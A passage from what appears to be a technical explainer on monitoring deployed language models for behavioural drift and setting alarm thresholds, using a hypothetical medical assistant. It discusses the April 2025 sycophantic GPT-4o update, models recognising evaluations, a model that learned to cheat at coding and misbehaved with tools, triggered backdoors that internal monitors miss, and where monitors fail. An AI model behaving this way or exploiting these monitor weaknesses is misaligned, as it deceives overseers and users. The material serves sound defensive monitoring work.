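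The false-alarm limit is measured in replies, so at 100,000 replies a day, a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 replies could permit around 100 false alarms daily. An operator who feeds the monitor 100 randomly chosen replies a day and wants at most one false alarm in 1,000 days needs a limit of one per 100,000 replies.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI "scribe" drafts notes and doctors edit them. The notes came from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe in the rheumatology department. Every monitor that adapted its guesses detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The version based on embeddings was among the fastest. A version that used yes-or-no questions generated by a language model was slower, but it helped explain the change by showing that doctors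 were restructuring the notes less and removing less unnecessary content. Many rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes, which an alarm alone would not have shown.

The method assumes that observations are independent, which Xie considers hard to justify for deployed language models because users react to earlier replies. The controlled tests also used large changes. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A rise in breaches from 0.1% to 0.2% is far harder to detect.

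### When the requests change instead

The main difficulty with live traffic is telling drift from a harmless change in requests, such as during a flu epidemic. Suppose the governor wrongly flags 2.8% of acceptable replies about children's doses but only 0.8% of other acceptable replies. If children's doses make up 10% of traffic, the overall false positive rate is 1.0%. If their share rises to 15% during the epidemic, the overall rate becomes 1.1%. The governor then flags about 1,194 replies a day, compared with 1,188 when breaches double. The CUSUM would raise an alarm after about two days in either case, and a better alarm rule would not help because the counts contain no information about the cause.

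One remedy is to stratify, which means comparing like with like. The operator sorts replies by type of request and calculates how many flags to expect from the day's actual mix:

$$m(t) = \sum_g n_g(t)\, r_g$$

where $n_g(t)$ is the number of replies of type $g$ that day and $r_g$ is the share flagged in the reference period. During the epidemic, $m(t)$ rises along with the flags, and $S$ stays low. A health service might not want its staff to read patients' messages to sort them. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that monitors requests through structured descriptions instead of the original text, in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

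How well stratifying works depends on the categories. If parents start asking about newborns instead of schoolchildren, a "children's doses" category won't show the change. But finer categories contain fewer replies each, so drift within them takes longer to detect. With ten equal types of 10,000 replies a day each, a doubling of breaches within one type takes about 12 days to detect. Ten separate charts also produce ten times as many false alarms as one.

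The operator can instead replay the same inputs at intervals, so that changes in users' requests can't explain changes in the replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* notes that outputs can also change without a model update, because of different processors or a request sent to a misconfigured server. The replies also need a separate score for each kind of behaviour. In the experiments in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a single overall score would have missed the drift because only some kinds of behaviour had changed.

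The most direct remedy is for people to read some of the flagged replies. If breaches have doubled, about 16% of flags are correct, but if only the requests have changed, about 8% are. A random sample of 200 flags would contain about 32 breaches in the first case and 16 in the second, a difference that chance would seldom hide. Two nurses could probably check the sample in a day. A random sample of 200 from all replies would be useless here, since most such samples would contain no breaches. But reading flagged replies does not reveal the breaches that the governor misses, and the governor's accuracy may have drifted too.

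### Drift within one conversation

Replies can also change during a single conversation. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists long prompts that degrade a model's output as a separate cause of apparent drift, alongside unannounced updates and changed inputs. The medical assistant might at first refuse to approve a double dose, then approve it after the patient has insisted six times. This would barely change the daily totals if few patients insist that long.

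Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, propose a measure for such changes. They start with an ordinary request, such as advice on settling a workplace dispute fairly, and have a language model rewrite it to add pressure. In the new version, the user must decide within five minutes, the colleague is a close friend, and the manager expects the user to take that friend's side. Each further round adds another source of pressure, such as emotional distress or deception. A program rates every reply for toxic language, unsafe advice, refusal and signs of reasoning, and collects the ratings in a list $\mathbf{m}$. Drift from one round to the next is the distance between successive lists:

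$$\Delta^{(t)} = \left\lVert \mathbf{m}(y^{(t+1)}) - \mathbf{m}(y^{(t)}) \right\rVert_2$$

where $y^{(t)}$ is the reply in round $t$.

A distance has no direction, so a reply that becomes safer counts as much as one that becomes more dangerous. Adding up the distances, as Jamshidi and colleagues do, doesn't fix this. If replies are rated only on risk, the distances between successive replies add up to 0.3 both in a conversation where the risk goes 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and in one where it goes 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, although only the first is getting steadily worse. The total can also never fall, so a rising total doesn't show that a conversation is getting worse. Subtracting the opening reply's risk from each later reply's risk would be more useful for a governor, because the sign shows whether the risk has risen or fallen.

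The ratings are crude. The reasoning rating counts phrases such as "because" and "therefore", and the unsafe-advice rating checks for 24 patterns. Jamshidi and colleagues tested three models from 2024, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and report that behaviour worsened under pressure, fastest in DeepSeek-V3. However, their drift tables contain symbols where the numbers should be, and their robustness scores conflict. Llama is the most robust in one table, at 0.62 against 0.46 for GPT-4o, but last in another, at 0.54, where GPT-4o leads with 0.93. Testing whole conversations is a sound idea, but these results do not establish how much any of the models drifts.

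### The Moral Anchor System

Some governors are designed to predict drift before it happens. *Moral Anchor System* (Ravindran, 2025) describes a governor that represents an AI system's "values" as three numbers, for usefulness, empathy and obedience to rules. The governor cannot observe these numbers directly, so it keeps a probability distribution over them, which it updates after each action. When the distribution becomes too uncertain, the governor sends an alert. A small neural network also forecasts the next five distributions from the last 50, so that the alert can come early. If a human dismisses three alerts in a row, the governor raises its threshold for sending them.

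Across the six configurations in the paper's results section, the system detected between 64% and 73% of the steps with drift and wrongly flagged between 55% and 59% of the steps without it. Random flagging would catch drift at the same rate as it raised false alarms, so the system beat chance by only 6 to 17 percentage points. The paper's summary gives 85% detection and a false positive rate that falls to 8% after the system has adapted, but neither figure appears in the results. The paper also reports a "drift reduction" of up to 73%, but this is the detection rate, and nobody measured whether the alerts prevented anything.

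Even if the 85% figure were correct, it would be weak evidence of how well the governor would work on a chatbot. The supervised systems were simple learning programs, not language models. They searched for the exit of a maze on a five-by-five grid, and Ravindran created drift by adding random noise to the table of numbers that guided their moves. The alert rule is also flawed because it responds to uncertainty about the system's values rather than to bad values. If an assistant consistently gave careless advice, the governor's estimate of its values could have little uncertainty and trigger no alert.

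### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Drift can reach users even when measurements are plentiful. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what the company knew before the release.

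The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

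Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update.

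An A/B test handles changing requests well. If the company assigns users at random, both versions receive the same mix of questions, and an epidemic affects both equally. The problem here was the statistic. People tend to like agreement, so a more sycophantic model can earn better ratings, and the measure moved in the direction that OpenAI regarded as improvement. A test on embeddings would probably have detected a difference too, but an update is supposed to change the replies, so that result would have added no information. The company needed a measure of sycophancy, or a rule that gave the testers' doubts more weight.

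Within two days of the release, monitoring and user feedback showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is human impressions and the A/B results look good. That rule would probably have stopped this update. It is harder to judge how often the rule would block harmless updates, because OpenAI's account does not include how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out to be harmless.

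## Detecting drift with fixed questions and internal readings

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, but it could have built one from a few dozen test questions, which are fixed questions that an operator asks a system repeatedly. If the company had asked the old and new versions of GPT-4o the same questions and counted each version's flattering answers, a change in users' requests could not have explained any difference between the two counts.

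The health service can investigate its chest-pain replies the same way, by giving both versions of the assistant the same saved questions. If the newer version recommends a doctor less often, the assistant has changed, and the difference can't be explained by a change in who uses the service.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an unchanged assistant may recommend seeing a doctor on Monday and not on Tuesday. The judge that scores the replies also makes mistakes. The operator has to know how much the scores can differ for these reasons alone.

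### Calibrating the questions

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an October 2026 preprint by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, borrows its method from how laboratories check a scale. They weigh the same object twice, weigh an object of known weight, and then state the smallest difference the scale can detect.

The main test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more access or resources than its task needs. Another 30 are about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. A language model wrote six paraphrases of each question, and Kaplan reviewed them. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A language-model judge sorts the replies, and only a clear answer in the right direction counts as "aligned", so a model that hedges about taking more resources gets no credit.

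Six paraphrases are not six independent pieces of evidence, because a model that mishandles one wording will probably mishandle the others. The calculation therefore treats each family of paraphrases as one unit. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the aligned shares for family $i$ before and after a change, the drift over $n$ families and its standard error are approximately

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_i), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

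where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Subtracting within each family removes the effect of some questions being harder than others.

The null test compares a model with itself. Each of 40 model configurations answered every self-interest question twice, and the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

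An operator who tests once a month needs a stricter null test than this, one that compares the unchanged system across days and servers as well as within one session. When Kaplan reran an unmodified model on a different server, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower, and the margin of error just excluded zero. The wider comparison is still needed, although most of that gap disappeared after Kaplan set aside replies that took no position, often because the model had misunderstood the question.

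Kaplan produced a known dose of drift by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a small dataset. Each dataset had 6,000 medical questions, and the dose was the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The comparison model trained on the same questions with only correct answers. The comparison matters because fine-tuning changes a model even when the data are harmless. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice alone.

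The detection limit is the smallest drift that the test would find 80% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a drift when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true drift were exactly that large, about half of all measurements would fall short. Adding another 0.84 standard errors brings 80% of them over the line:

$$\text{detection limit} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

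For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, the smallest detectable drift in self-interest was about 3 points with reasoning on. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, whose answers varied more. To detect a 5-point drift in those cases, Kaplan would need 50 to 140 question families instead of 30. A better judge would help much less, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise.

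The health service can use the same arithmetic to decide how many questions to ask. It needs about 290 independent replies from each version to detect a fall from 30% to 20% in chest-pain replies that recommend a doctor. Correlation among paraphrases can triple the number needed. It would need about 23,500 replies from each version to detect a rise in breaches from 0.1% to 0.2%, so test questions are a poor way to count rare breaches. They work better when the assistant gives the wanted answer often but not always, because then its score can rise or fall.

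Kaplan is only partly right to argue that the judge doesn't have to be very good, since a fixed bias affects both versions equally and cancels. A separate judge for medical advice recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful. Such a judge creates no false drift, but it understates real drift by about a quarter unless the operator corrects for its errors.

The study also has one author and covers only two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. In the main check on the judge, Kaplan labelled 20 replies by hand and an AI assistant labelled all 60. Most doses had only one training run. All the drift was induced deliberately, so nobody yet knows how well the test detects the kind of change a supplier's update might cause.

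### The same model with reasoning on and off

The most important result comes from Kaplan's test of each fine-tuned version of Qwen with reasoning switched on and off, a setting that operators often change to save money. Drift is in percentage points relative to the version trained on correct advice, and the last two columns give the share of harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
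|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

At 75% harmful data, the same weights showed a shift of 30 points with reasoning off but only 1.2 points with reasoning on. An operator who tested only with reasoning on could not tell that shift from chance.

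Even a little reasoning hid most of this drift. When Kaplan stopped the model after 256 tokens, usually before it had finished reasoning, the drift at 75% fell from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, 256 tokens of repeated dots in place of reasoning seemed to reduce it from 23 points to 15, but the evidence that filler had an effect was weak.

At the 75% dose, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies, so the model did not seem to be concealing bad conclusions. A simpler explanation is that the harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples that include reasoning and checking whether the drift still disappears. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training a chance to take effect.

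The health service's signed record of the approved configuration should therefore include the reasoning setting. If staff switch reasoning off to get faster replies, patients receive answers from a configuration that may never have passed a test.

Fine-tuning also led the models to leave more replies unfinished, which can be measured without a judge. The unmodified Qwen almost never used up its 8,000 tokens before answering, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the version trained only on harmful advice did so on 40%. An operator could count unfinished replies every day with almost no extra work. A rise would show that the model had changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

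### Reading drift inside the model

An operator with access to the model's activations can look for drift without judging any answers. The usual method uses a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as the model's average activations when prompted to show the trait minus its average activations when prompted to suppress it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predict the changes in personality that narrow fine-tuning produces. Adding activation along a harmful direction also makes a model misbehave, and subtracting it suppresses the misbehaviour.

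Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) under prompts for honesty and (1, 1) under prompts for dishonesty. The difference between them, scaled to length 1, is the honesty direction, (1, 0). If an update moves the model's usual activation from (2, 1) to (1.5, 4), its honesty reading falls by 0.5. The larger change in the second number does not affect the reading.

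Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor from seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. For each trait $t$, the reading is

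$$\Delta s_t = (\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{before}}) \cdot \mathbf d_t$$

where $\bar{\mathbf h}$ is the average activation over 115 neutral prompts and $\mathbf d_t$ is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. A small statistical model then uses the seven readings to predict how often the language model will give misaligned answers.

They tested this on 468 copies of four open models, saved at different stages of fine-tuning. A copy counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 copies.

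| What the monitor used | Dangerous copies missed | Safe copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) |
| Total size of the change in activations | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) |

The choice of traits mattered, because seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous copies. However, the 468 copies came from only 36 training runs, so they provide less evidence than 468 independent copies would.

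The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged 4 before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 afterwards. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a lightweight screen to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

The seven-trait monitor also depended heavily on calibration. Nghiem and colleagues applied the same kind of statistical model to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibrating it, and it missed every dangerous copy. Calibrating it on the Qwen model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%, but recalibration did not make the monitor reliable when the starting model was already misaligned. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses persona vectors to audit open models, also leaves open whether its findings carry over to other models or survive fine-tuning. Like the probes that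 check single replies, the seven-trait monitor may therefore stop working after a major change of model, which is when it would be most useful.

### Where the readings and the behaviour disagree

Kaplan used the code from Nghiem and colleagues to take internal readings of the same fine-tuned models. At 75% harmful data, Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. Qwen's self-interest drift had also reached 71% of its full size with reasoning off, but only about 10% with reasoning on, so the internal reading revealed a change that the ordinary test missed.

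On Llama the agreement was looser than Kaplan suggests. At 75%, the power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while behaviour had drifted 18.6 points out of 30.6, or 61%. The margins of error on the behaviour are wide, but an operator could not have used the reading to predict how much the behaviour would change.

A more serious problem is that harmless training also moves the readings. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice did not make it behave worse on self-interest, but it shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found a similar pattern in 24 versions of another Qwen model, each trained to have a different trait. One direction shared by all of them accounted for about half of the typical shift, and even versions trained for opposite traits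 did not move in opposite directions.

The remedy is a matched comparison, such as the one Nghiem and colleagues made by training some models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. Llama's activations moved 72% as far with the safe answers as with the dangerous ones. The seven readings together still separated the two groups well, with a miss rate of 6.2% and a false positive rate of 0.9%. A health service can make such a comparison if it fine-tunes its own assistant, but usually not if it rents the model.

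Parekh (2026) claims in *CANARY* that a monitor can detect training data with only 1% harmful examples and doesn't react at all to harmless fine-tuning. CANARY subtracts the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, then removes the features associated with writing style. The score is the squared size of what remains. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, CANARY separated contaminated from clean versions almost perfectly at every contamination level from 1% to 20%. The output-based method Parekh used for comparison detected no contamination below 7.5%.

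The results do not fit CANARY's own formula for its detection limit, which assumes that the score shifts in proportion to the harmful share of the data. The effect at 20% should therefore be 20 times the effect at 1%, but Parekh reports nearly equal effects of 3.67 and 3.28 standard deviations. CANARY may be reacting to something other than the amount of harmful data. It gave no signal on harmless data, but that data was legal text and random tokens rather than correct medical advice. The method also did less well on one of the four models tested, and the largest of the four had only about 2 billion parameters. The 1% limit is tentative until somebody repeats the test on larger models with a matched benign dataset.

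Internal readings can also miss behaviour that depends on a trigger. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a model trained to act maliciously only when its input contained a particular trigger. Without the trigger, both the behaviour and the reading for "evil" stayed near normal. Neutral prompts would not expose such a model, nor would test questions that lacked the trigger.

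### Two proposals for continuous moral measurement

Other researchers have proposed permanent measures of a model's ethics. These measures need the same checks as Kaplan's questions: a null test, a known dose and a detection limit. Two proposals from 2025 lack most of these checks.

*The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates its own ethical scenarios, scores a model's replies and adjusts the next scenarios in response. This avoids a fixed set of questions that developers could train on, but it brings back the problem of changing traffic, because the score can fall from one cycle to the next if the questions get harder, even when the model hasn't got worse.

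The overall score combines ratings for language, safety and reasoning. The reasoning rating measures how similar the reply is in meaning to the prompt, so a reply that repeated the question would do very well. The safety rating subtracts a function of toxicity from 1:

$$s = 1 - \sigma(0.85 \times \text{toxicity})$$

Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, even a reply with no toxicity gets only 0.5 on the toxicity term. If toxicity can't be negative, the weights limit the overall score to 0.825, but the highest reported score is 1.00.

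Jamshidi and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek on 500 scenarios and concluded that moral reasoning is stable over time because ethical scores had almost no correlation with response latency, the time a model takes to answer. But a model's ethics could change completely between January and June while its response speed stayed the same. They defined a score for stability across cycles but reported no value for it. They included no null test, known dose or detection limit, so the results cannot show whether the system would detect drift.

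Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, proposes a measure that is easier to check. A classifier sorts replies into five groups: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and irrelevant. With $p_i$ for the share in group $i$, the "ethical entropy" is

$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy measures how spread out the replies are, regardless of their quality. A model that gives a misaligned answer every time has an entropy of 0, the best possible score. A model that answers a delicate question safely half the time and justifiably refuses the other half has an entropy of 0.69, even though both responses are acceptable. Fadli reports almost the same average, 0.70, for less-aligned models.

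The reported drift is also impossible over the length of the test. Less-aligned models supposedly gained 0.013 units of entropy per step in simulations of 1,000 steps, which would add up to 13, but entropy across five groups cannot exceed $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

Fadli repeated each experiment 20 times, which gives a useful estimate of noise, and found that the classifier contributed only 4% of the variance. This agrees with Kaplan's finding that the judge adds little noise. But Fadli did not use the repeats to set the alarm's threshold, which is an entropy change of more than 0.001. The final entropy of the tuned models varied by about 0.03 between trials. The alarm uses 50 replies per check, and moving one reply out of an otherwise uniform group changes entropy by about 0.1, a hundred times the threshold, so the alarm would sound almost constantly.

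The experiments also do not vary alignment in graded steps. They compare less-aligned models with more-aligned ones, which for Claude and Gemini are different releases. Because these contrasts are large, the experiments cannot show how small a change the measure would detect.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

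*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this recognition in the activations of six models. In all six, a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with a detection score above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects the model's answers. Test prompts also often differ from real messages in style, and a probe might detect only that difference.

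Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before. Kaplan also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The questions in Kaplan's study were easy to recognise as tests. Two judge models gave them an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. However, answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not drift more or less than answers to the others. Qwen mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, when its prompt contained 100 examples of harmful medical advice, and that condition produced no measurable drift. These results make it less likely that recognition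 distorted the study. They provide little evidence about a model that deliberately behaves well during tests, because Kaplan did not test one.

A model can also do well on tests without recognising that it is being tested. Kaplan describes earlier work in which a model learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training with chat-style prompts, the model looked safe in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks with tools. A health service whose assistant books appointments should therefore test it on bookings as well as conversation.

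The best questions probably look exactly like real messages. The service could take 300 old messages from patients, remove anything that identifies the sender, and store the approved assistant's answers to all of them. Each month it could send 50 unused messages through the same channel as real ones and at ordinary hours. It could then compare the new answers with the stored ones, even after the supplier had withdrawn the approved version. The set would last only six months, and adding messages would require access to the approved version. The service would therefore need to store far more answers at the start than it expected to use in the first year.

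## Turning a score into an action

After a governor scores a reply, the operator must decide what to do with it. That decision depends on how often the governor is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The possible responses

For the medical assistant, the main choices are these:

| Response | What happens | Cost when the governor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The patient receives the reply | A breach reaches the patient |
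| Log | The patient receives the reply, and the service keeps a record | A breach still reaches the patient, and staff later read records of good replies |
| Warn | The patient receives the reply with a caution | Patients learn to ignore cautions |
| Rewrite | Another model edits the reply | The edit may spoil a good reply |
| Regenerate | The assistant writes a new reply | The patient waits, and the new reply may be worse |
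| Block | The patient receives a fixed message | A parent does not get a correct dose |
| Refer to a person | A nurse reads the reply before release | The patient waits, and a nurse loses time |
| Stop the system | Nobody receives replies | Every patient loses the service |

Logging protects nobody immediately, but it lets operators see what a threshold would have blocked before they enforce it. Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models it hosts rates text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and customers choose the level at which it blocks. Microsoft's *Content filtering* also describes an "annotate only" setting, which returns the ratings without blocking anything. Stopping the system makes sense when every reply is suspect, for example after a signature check fails.

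An operator can combine responses, such as blocking an action and handing control to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a governor for Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs commands on the user's computer. When the governor blocks a command, the assistant receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands control to the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. The limit matters because the governor could miss a bad action on each new attempt.

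### Why most flags are wrong

On an average day the medical assistant's governor catches 95 of the 100 breaches and wrongly flags 999 acceptable replies. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%$$

More than nine in ten flags are mistaken, although the governor classifies 99% of replies correctly. Catching every breach would raise precision, the share of flags that are correct, only to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%, so an operator who wants higher precision should usually work on reducing false positives first.

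Precision measured on a test set with many breaches is a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applied one detector to three datasets. In two of them, 100% and 82% of the items were genuine positives, and the detector's precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, only 10.5% were genuine positives and precision fell to 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicts. The detector wrongly flagged about 36% of negative items, but the first two datasets contained few or none.

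The base rate can also change which detector is preferable. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, a combination of detectors had 9.4 times the false positive rate of one detector used alone. If 1% of images were synthetic, the combination's precision would be 12.8%, compared with 56.5% for the single detector.

Even with the right base rate, the formula can give the wrong precision, because the error rates can change too. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested models that look for design flaws in software workflows. One model's benchmark error rates predicted a precision of 77.9% on an outside set of workflows. The actual precision was 71.7%, and the false positive rate was 14.9% instead of the benchmark's 9.5%.

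### When acting is worth the cost

The governor can still be useful with a precision of 8.7%. If a missed breach can put a child in hospital and a false alarm means one phone call for a parent, eleven false alarms for each breach caught may be acceptable.

Suppose the probability that a particular reply is a breach is $p$. Blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, because blocking does harm only if the reply was acceptable. Passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is cheaper when $p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, which rearranges to

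$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed breach does 1,000 units of harm and a wrongly blocked reply does 50, the governor should block any reply with more than a 4.8% chance of being a breach. This rule applies to each reply's own probability, $p$. Flagged replies have an 8.7% chance of being breaches on average, but a reply that only just crosses the governor's flagging threshold has a lower chance, which may be too low to justify blocking it.

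With more than two responses, the operator can compare all their expected costs. Suppose a warning costs 1 unit and halves the expected harm, and a nurse's review costs 20 units and always reaches the right answer. The costs are then $1000p$ for passing, $1 + 500p$ for warning, 20 for referral and $50(1-p)$ for blocking. The cheapest choice changes with $p$:

| Probability of a breach | Cheapest response |
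|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Pass |
| 0.2% to 3.8% | Warn |
| 3.8% to 60% | Refer to a nurse |
| Above 60% | Block |

These figures are invented, and a health service would be uncomfortable putting a number on a child's injury. But any threshold implies a ratio between how bad the two errors are. A service that blocks only above 50% treats a wrongly blocked reply as just as bad as a wrong dose.

### Making the score a probability

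The cost rule works only if the governor's score is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of replies that score 0.2 are breaches. Few governors produce such a score automatically. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains that many guard models write a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" and don't directly output a probability for each class. Developers can use the probability that the model assigned to the word as a score, but it may not match how often the verdict is right.

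The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that output only a label had an error of 4.3%. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, reduced this to 1.5%. With a constant of 2, for example, a logit of 3 becomes 1.5 and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.82.

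A second guard in the same study reasoned before it answered, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would change almost nothing. When the researchers required a false positive rate of 1%, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level. An operator who chooses a reasoning judge for its explanations may lose fine control of the threshold.

A low calibration error can also be misleading when breaches are rare. A governor that gave every reply to the medical assistant's users a 0.1% chance of being a breach would be perfectly calibrated and would catch nothing. The operator needs to check calibration among the high scores, where the decisions are made, and separately check that breaches score higher than acceptable replies. A model can do well on one check and badly on the other. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six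 models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint, and the one that ranked cases best was the worst calibrated.

Training data create another problem, because developers often train governors on sets in which about half the examples are breaches. On such a set, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In the medical assistant's traffic the odds before reading a reply are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are

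$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{999} \approx 0.009$$

or a probability of about 0.9%. Under the invented costs, a reply that scored 0.9 would earn a warning, whereas an operator who took the score literally would block it.

Thresholds do not transfer well either. Across the six hint models, the threshold that gave a 2% false alarm rate varied more than threefold, so replacing the model without resetting the threshold could greatly change the number of alarms. A new kind of task can have the same effect. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a threshold at which none of 192 acceptable replies from either of two AI models raised an alarm. On new tasks, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 acceptable replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

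Setting a threshold also takes labelled breaches, which are rare. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examined a clinical system that releases low-risk cases and refers the rest to people. Its method needed at least nine labelled examples of the dangerous event to set a usable threshold, but the 31 cases set aside for this contained about seven on average. Without enough examples, the system sent most cases to human review. The medical assistant's operator would have to label about 9,000 randomly chosen replies to expect nine breaches.

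### Screening twice

A second check on the flagged replies can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the second check also catches 95% of breaches and flags 1% of acceptable replies, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones.

The last row below shows what happens if the second stage instead repeats 30% of the first stage's false alarms:

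| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
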